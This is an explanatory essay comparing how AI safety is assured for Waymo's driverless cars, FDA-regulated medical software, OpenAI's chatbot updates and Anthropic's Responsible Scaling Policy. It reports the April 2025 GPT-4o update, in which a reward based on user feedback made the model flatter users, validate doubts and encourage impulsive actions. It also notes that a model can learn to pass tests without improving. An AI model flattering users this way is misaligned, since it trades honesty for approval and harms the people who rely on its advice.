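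Daedalean's landing aid can switch itself off and leave the landing to the pilot, but a Waymo car has no human driver, so it must bring itself to a safe stop. Remote staff can answer its queries about a confusing scene, but they do not drive it. The car's operational design domain limits its driving by conditions such as location, road type and weather.

### The four standards

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, which deals with harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit that applies the brakes on a motorway. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily the people involved could avoid that harm. Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, whereas aviation's strictest level is A. The rating for avoiding harm normally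 assumes a driver who can brake or steer. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Waymo's account of its method, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers have not yet agreed how to count a driverless car's own ability to avoid the harm.

A driverless car can cause harm even when nothing in it has broken. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian when dazzled by low sun. ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, redesign the system to handle those they find, and keep searching for others. Most neural network errors fall into this category, because a network can give a wrong answer while its hardware and code work as designed.

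ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It covers requirements for the trained component, how data is chosen and checked, testing, and monitoring after release, much as EASA's learning assurance does in aviation. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the safety argument as a whole. It calls for a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it leaves the structure to the developer and sets no minimum test scores. American law does not require companies to follow any of the four standards.

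### Waymo's safety case

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless ride service poses no unreasonable risk. The phrase resembles the definition of vehicle safety in American law. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral ideas make it unacceptable in a given context. Engineers cannot measure this, so Waymo breaks the claim down into acceptance criteria, each of which states an acceptable level of one kind of risk and has a target that the company can check.

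Favarò and colleagues sort the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placement of the sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as driving too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, and include a malicious person getting into a car.

One of Waymo's tests for behavioural hazards simulates only conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out of a side street. Engineers compare the software's response with that of a modelled driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average human driver. The software has to do at least as well as the modelled driver across each group of scenarios. Waymo classifies each test by features such as the severity of the possible harm and who caused the conflict, so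 that staff can see which situations no test covers.

For every method, Waymo argues in its safety case that the criterion is reasonable and that the evidence for meeting it is credible. The staff who write it also record the limitations of each argument and the alternatives they rejected, to guard against collecting only favourable evidence. They work separately from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

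Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo builds its safety case but do not publish the case itself. An outsider can therefore judge whether the structure makes sense, but not whether the evidence supports the claims.

### How Waymo approves a release

Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) described how Waymo decides whether a software version may carry passengers without a driver. Reviewers apply twelve criteria. Some concern performance, such as the predicted collision rate compared with a human benchmark, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the development process, such as whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses. Cybersecurity is one of the twelve, so Waymo considers deliberate attacks in the same review as accidents, whereas aviation reviews them separately.

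Each method's owner proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board approves the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. But the company has not published the numbers for the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators would first have to agree on what to measure.

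The board makes a qualitative judgement from all twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Waymo does not calculate an overall figure for risk, because its engineers do not think anyone can yet add up such different risks.

The board also decides how to introduce a release. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, start with a few cars, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where the company is less sure of the software. A mileage cap limits how many people an undiscovered defect can affect, though it does not make any single trip safer.

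In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and checked that staff followed the policies. They found that the programme met both ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance arguments, and an industry guide to assessing safety cases. This is useful evidence that Waymo does what it has described, but the audit covered the company's processes and did not certify any software release as safe. TÜV SÜD also has no legal power to take a car off the road.

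### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked whether test driving alone could show that driverless cars are safe. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the number of death-free miles needed to show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse is

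3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same cars about 400 years. The margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k of the count, so a 20 percent margin needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

The baseline also changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the first requirement to 224 million miles. Neither rate suits Waymo very well, since national averages include rural roads and freeways, where driving is quite different from city taxi work.

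By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Those miles included fatal crashes, though. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then struck and killed the rider.

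Waymo's driving does not seem to have caused either crash, but a fair comparison has to count both, because the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that were not the driver's fault. With two deaths, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence rises from 275 million to about 580 million miles. Two deaths in 271 million miles would be consistent with a true rate between 0.1 and 2.7 per 100 million miles, and the human average is well inside that range.

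### What the crash data show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same number of miles gives a more precise estimate of injury rates. Waymo publishes data online comparing its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Waymo crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and they count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

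| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count and are based on a human rate assumed to be exact. They leave out errors in the comparison itself, which could matter more.

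Unreported human crashes could cause one such error. Waymo's researchers assume that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, and they raise the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. They make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably favours the human drivers. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars.

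The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 percent, perhaps because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's staff wrote most of this research, which is a reason for caution, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of crash types cannot show how often crashes happen per mile.

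The evidence that Waymo's service has been safer than the average driver on the same city streets is strong for injuries but much weaker for deaths. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, and three crashes are too few to separate the two. The company drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles. The software also keeps changing, so the total combines the records of many versions, and a good average can hide a defect in the newest one.

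### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to block buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars running this software would stop for a school bus, then drive on while its lights were still flashing because the software determined that they were blocking it.

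This is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 describes. The car detected the bus and no part failed, but a rule meant to make it drive considerately led it past children. Waymo's release review includes a check on traffic rules, but the company did not explain in the recall report why this version passed the review.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case, they had updated all 3,067 affected cars. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December, its Safety Board decided on a formal recall.

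By then Waymo believed its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, but the Austin school district had reported five more incidents in November (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day, but couldn't require it to, because Texas law gives local bodies little power over driverless cars. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

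One of the later incidents had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Two months before the incident, Waymo had announced that TÜV SÜD's auditors found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice.

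Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a comparison with human drivers might make Waymo look no worse than the traffic around it. But a software error repeats in every car that has the same version, whereas a person who ignores a stop arm does so in only one car.

The case is still open. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 cars to check whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin, fewer than the district's own count, and six in Atlanta. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. If that holds, later changes may have solved the problem, although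 a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

None of this would have shown up in the crash data, because no car hit anyone. Field monitoring and the cameras on the buses revealed it.

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo could reduce the risk before it had a software fix by shrinking the operational design domain. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. They could also enter closed construction zones on freeways, so Waymo restricted freeway driving.

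### Recalls, permits and approvals

American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none tests how well software drives. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it can investigate defects, demand information and order recalls. In the school-bus case, it asked Waymo whether it planned a recall, and Waymo filed one without being ordered to. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica.

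Regulators' power to order recalls gives Waymo a strong reason to find and fix problems, but they usually use it only after something has gone wrong on the road. In comments to the federal government in 2021, Waymo proposed going slightly further, with regulation that would begin with companies certifying their own detailed safety cases. Regulators could then examine a company's safety argument, though the company would still be judging its own evidence.

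In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can run driverless cars in a stated operational design domain, and another from the Public Utilities Commission before it can carry paying passengers. Either agency can suspend its permit, and in 2023 both suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as designed, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. DMV officials said the company had at first shown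 them video that ended before the dragging.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension and recalled 950 cars in November. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks after the accident and did not have to prove a defect in the software first. But the agency depended on the company for its evidence, as the FAA did with Boeing, and a permit issued in advance had not prevented the accident.

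On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted Regulation 185 on fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses and lorries, among other vehicles. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must get approval from a national authority before selling a vehicle, and the other countries then generally accept that approval. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after governments receive formal notice of them, so probably no vehicle has yet been approved under this one.

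The manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also needs a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk throughout the vehicle's life. According to UN News (2026), auditors check the safety management system, and the manufacturer must show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. After launch, it must monitor its vehicles and report problems.

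On paper, this is close to what Waymo already does. The main difference is that an authority under the UN rules can refuse approval if the safety case or the audit falls short, whereas TÜV SÜD checked a programme that Waymo had chosen to open to it.

The rules still leave much to judgement. According to the law firm Sidley (2026), a parallel text for countries that do not use UN approvals relies on this kind of assurance instead of stated performance figures. That lets the rules fit different designs, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) concludes that earlier UN and European rules have a related weakness, because they take human driving as the baseline and leave it unclear how to deal with anything beyond accident statistics. Such a baseline can miss problems like the school-bus violations,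 which injured nobody.

The United States does not take part in the UN approval system. The parallel text, due for a vote at the same June session, would apply in the US only through new federal rules, so Waymo still needs no federal approval at home. Even where approval is required, the school-bus defect would have been hard to catch during initial approval, because it arrived in an update to cars already carrying passengers. An authority would have had to examine the update as well to stop it.

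## Medical devices and chatbots: changing a model after release

American makers of medical devices have less freedom than Waymo to update their software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most moderate- and high-risk devices before anyone can sell them. The manufacturer must go back to the agency before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which often includes retraining a neural network.

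A chatbot company can decide on its own to replace the model that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and began rolling back the change three days after the new version had reached all users.

### Why retraining needed a new application

Medical devices reach the American market by three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective. Many others need only a 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the third route, De Novo.

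Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Hospitals send the company new scans every month, and retraining on them would probably improve the detector. But each significant change would need its own application and months of review, so the company has good reason to leave the model unchanged. When the FDA finished its first guidance on the problem in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the machine learning devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. An adaptive model, like the FAA's learning systems, keeps changing in use.

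A locked model is easier to assess, but it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or begin treating different patients. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan to address this problem. A manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, along with the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

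The FDA had authorised at least one device on this basis before Congress wrote the idea into law. Caption Guidance, which helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart, had a change plan when it received De Novo authorisation in February 2020. The FDA's rule for that new category of device requires a protocol for future changes, including test methods and acceptance criteria.

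Congress gave change plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application. The FDA explained in a webinar that the section covers every type of device, but the agency has written separate guidance for AI, which it reissued in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). Regulators elsewhere are taking a similar approach. In September 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

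### The three parts of a change plan

The plan first describes the modifications. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, before the reissue) recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The maker of the brain-scan detector might propose retraining it on more scans, enabling it to accept images from another brand of scanner, or improving it for a group of patients who were rare in the original data. The plan also states how often the maker expects to update the detector and whether every hospital will get the same version.

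The modification protocol explains how the company will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance and release each update. The FDA wants companies to keep test data separate from training data and generally to collect the two from different hospitals. The company needs to link each modification to its own test, much as developers of airborne software must link each requirement to a test.

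The company tests every new version against both the original device and the latest one. If it used only the latest version, small losses could build up. For example, if each update were allowed to lose two percentage points, ten updates could add up to a 20-point loss even though each one passed.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change affects another, and describes their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together. For instance, retraining might make the detector more sensitive to faint marks, and a new scanner might produce more faint marks that are not blood.

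FDA staff review the plan together with the device and can ask for revisions. If they are still not satisfied, they can authorise the device without the plan. Once the plan is in force, the company runs the tests itself and keeps the records. A significant change outside the plan, or one the company did not test as agreed, will probably need a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court to stop the sales.

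Unlike EASA, the FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, though it suggests limiting how far such updates can go.

### A worked example

Suppose the plan allows the company to retrain the detector if the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is at least 90 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the detector finds. The lower bound allows for luck in the choice of test cases.

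The retrained detector finds 465 of 500 bleeds, or 93 percent. The lower bound is the sensitivity p at which a result this good or better would happen only 5 percent of the time. If X is the number of bleeds found, then

P(X ≥ 465 | n = 500, p) = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.908, or 90.8 percent. The update passes.

With a smaller test set, the detector might find 186 of 200 bleeds, which is also 93 percent, but the lower bound is 89.3 percent and the update fails. A detector with a true sensitivity of only 90 percent would score 93 percent or higher about 9 percent of the time on this test, compared with about 1 percent on the larger one. The detector would have to find at least 188 of the 200 bleeds to pass.

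The manufacturer also has a reason to collect more scans. If the detector's true sensitivity is 93 percent, it has about a 35 percent chance of passing a test with 200 cases and about a 74 percent chance with 500.

As with the runway network, repeated attempts would weaken the test. An inadequate detector would have up to a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The FDA expects the manufacturer to commit in the protocol to recording a failure and not releasing the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

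The plan needs a limit on false alarms as well as a lower limit on sensitivity, because a detector that raised the alarm for every scan would find every bleed. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that warns staff when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The retrained version must give significantly fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

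### Why the intended use has to stay fixed

In a second version of the same example, retraining lets the software predict that a patient will become unstable, an ability nobody had planned. The company would like to advertise this, but the plan has no test for predictions, so the company needs a new application. The FDA assesses an unplanned ability before the company can offer it, even if it looks like an improvement.

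Another hypothetical device helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. Under its plan, the company can extend the software to other smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum, but it cannot switch to heat-sensing cameras or offer the software directly to patients. A patient may photograph the wrong mark or take a reassuring answer as a reason not to see a doctor, and tests with doctors would not have measured those risks.

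A device's intended use determines what the test measures. For the brain-scan detector, it settles which patients belong in the test set, who decides whether a bleed is really there, and which mistakes matter. If the use changes, a sensitivity of 93 percent may no longer be informative. Section 515C therefore requires that changes made under a plan stay within the device's intended use.

The acceptance limit has to be measurable because the FDA approves changes in advance. If the plan required only that the detector "remain clinically useful", the FDA would in effect be letting the manufacturer decide after each test what counted as useful.

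### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave a fuller account of the failed update a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had released five major updates aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024.

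To make such an update, OpenAI trains the model further on good example answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers test many small changes separately, combine them, and evaluate the combined model before launch.

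The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward favoured agreement. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

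OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review. Results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health.

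Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process included no test for it, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and discouraged sycophancy in its published rules for model behaviour.

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the vague doubts of some of its experts. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI describes the launch as a company decision and doesn't name the person or committee that made it.

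The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

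Waymo took eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident to update its whole fleet. OpenAI was much faster, partly because it could return to an existing version, while Waymo had to write a fix. However, a rollback cannot undo advice that people have already followed. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence was qualitative judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

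### Which parts of a change plan a lab could use

A change plan would probably not have stopped the April update by itself. A manufacturer can set a limit only for a problem it has thought to measure, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The impact assessment might have helped more, because a reviewer who had to explain how the new reward would interact with the old ones would have had reason to ask whether users favor flattery.

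ChatGPT also has no intended use narrow enough for the FDA's method. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using the chatbot for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. This shift changed the harm that an over-agreeable answer could do, even though the product's official purpose had stayed the same.

A lab could still write limits for particular behaviours. For example, it could test the old and new models on separate sets of 2,000 prompts in which the user says something false, and require the 95 percent upper bound on the increase in agreement to stay below two percentage points. If both models agree with about 10 percent of the false statements, sampling error puts that bound about 1.6 points above the measured increase, so the measured increase would have to be less than about 0.4 points.

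Such a test would cover only the kind of conversation it sampled. A model might correct a false statement about history and still tell an angry user that their family deserves to be cut off. The lab would need several tests and would have to keep their prompts out of training, or the model could learn to pass the tests without becoming less sycophantic in general.

Much of the FDA's procedure can apply to a model with no fixed intended use. A lab could list its planned changes, set the limits before seeing any results, compare each version with an older one as well as the latest, and assess the changes in combination. It could also decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback and record every failed test. Labs already set some limits in advance, in the form of capability thresholds for severe risks.

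The FDA's advance permission for changes would not work for general-purpose models, because the FDA can give it only when it knows roughly what each change will do. A new version of a general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody listed in advance. Under the FDA's approach, each new ability would be a reason to apply again, so a lab could need a new application for almost every major update.

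An experienced tester may notice a fault in a model before anyone has a way to measure it. The FDA mostly avoids this problem by limiting devices to narrow uses, while OpenAI has promised to act on qualitative doubts. Stopping a launch over every vague doubt would be unworkable, but a promise to take doubts seriously leaves leaders with the same discretion they had in April. A lab could instead require its leaders to investigate any doubt that several testers share and to write down why they are going ahead. Outsiders still couldn't enforce that rule unless a contract or a law gave them the power, whereas a device maker that ignores its plan can lose the right to sell the device.

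### Devices built on generative models

American law defines a medical device by the use its maker intends, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general chatbot therefore usually falls outside the FDA's authority, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. But a product that used the same model to diagnose disease would normally be a device.

The FDA has spent several years deciding how to assess such products. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss how to regulate devices that use generative AI, from design through use. In its summary for that meeting, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate them. MedTech Dive reports that the committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Sycophancy matters in these devices because a chatbot that agrees with a depressed patient's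 worst thoughts could do serious harm.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper consists largely of ideas and 26 questions for the public. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency has therefore not yet made rules specifically for these devices. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market was using generative AI "in a regulated way".

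One proposal bases the amount of evidence required on how important the device's output is to the patient's care and how independently the device acts. The law firm Katten describes this as a two-axis framework. It resembles EASA's combination of severity classes and authority levels.

The FDA is also considering a competency-based assessment, inspired by how doctors qualify. According to Katten, a device would first undergo benchmark tests outside patient care, and its developer would then confirm the results in clinical use. The FDA said it would adapt the method to the technical and legal needs of device regulation, according to a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

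An exam like the ones doctors take would suit a product that can receive almost any question, because those exams do not cover every case a doctor will meet either. But they work partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually handle easier ones. A language model may solve a difficult case and then get a simple dose wrong, or give a different answer when someone rewords the question. Developers would need to test many versions of the same case and repeat each one, which is at least easy to do with software.

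Changes after release are harder to control when the device maker does not own the model. Suppose a company builds a symptom checker on a frontier lab's model, and the lab then retrains that model to be friendlier. The device may then behave differently even though the company has not changed it. The company could keep using the old version for as long as the lab offers it. It would have difficulty writing a change plan because it does not know what data or rewards the lab will use next. Katten notes that monitoring after release may therefore have to include the lab's model as well as the manufacturer's own.

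The discussion paper also raises the possibility of master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The FDA already uses master files for materials and components. A supplier gives confidential information directly to the agency, which can consult it when assessing a customer's device. A lab could use one to explain how it trained and tested its model without revealing trade secrets to device makers. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

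This could let the FDA, which can refuse a product, review some of a frontier lab's evidence. But the FDA would be deciding about the symptom checker and could not stop the lab from updating its chatbot. The lab might also decide that medical customers are too small a part of its business to justify the work.

The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 responses, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as conflicting. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the respondents. The FDA has made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Until the FDA issues guidance on generative devices, a company that wants to sell one will have to work out with the agency what evidence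 is enough, much as Daedalean has done with EASA and the FAA.

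## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its outside review

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to publish rules on when it would hold back a model. These rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, set some limits before anyone knew the test results, much as a device maker does in a change plan. But Anthropic can change its own limits, and by July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times.

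### The original promise

The policy's first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release.

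The policy could work only if its tests gave early warning. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It would test again after every fourfold increase and set each test to trigger while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous ability. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would then be tested again at four times the effective compute, before it became dangerous.

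Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence.

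Version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, dropped the sixfold margin and raised the maximum interval between assessments from three months to six. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

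Dropping the margin probably reduced protection only slightly, since Anthropic could not measure the margin. Regulators also change rules that prove unworkable, but they usually publish a proposal and take comments first, as EASA did with Issue 03 of its Concept Paper. Anthropic can change its policy with only its own board's approval.

### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could provide such help.

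Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only ordinary internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Writing a good plan does not prove that someone could carry it out in a laboratory, so the trial could not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason for more protection, as a certification authority would.

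The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers to block help with such weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also lists access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and stronger security for the model weights.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may well be true. An aircraft maker could make a similar argument about a requirement it was about to miss, but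 the aviation authority would decide whether to accept it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers also did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this gap in August 2026. Until then, an outsider reading the policy would have had no reason to suspect it.

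### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to stop

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, for models that can automate AI research. But it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0.

The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other labs did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks all frontier labs should do. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one lab paused to add safeguards while the others kept developing models, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic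 concedes that this had not yet happened.

The policy now sets out two standards for each threshold:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
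| Standing in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument, but covering well-funded teams |
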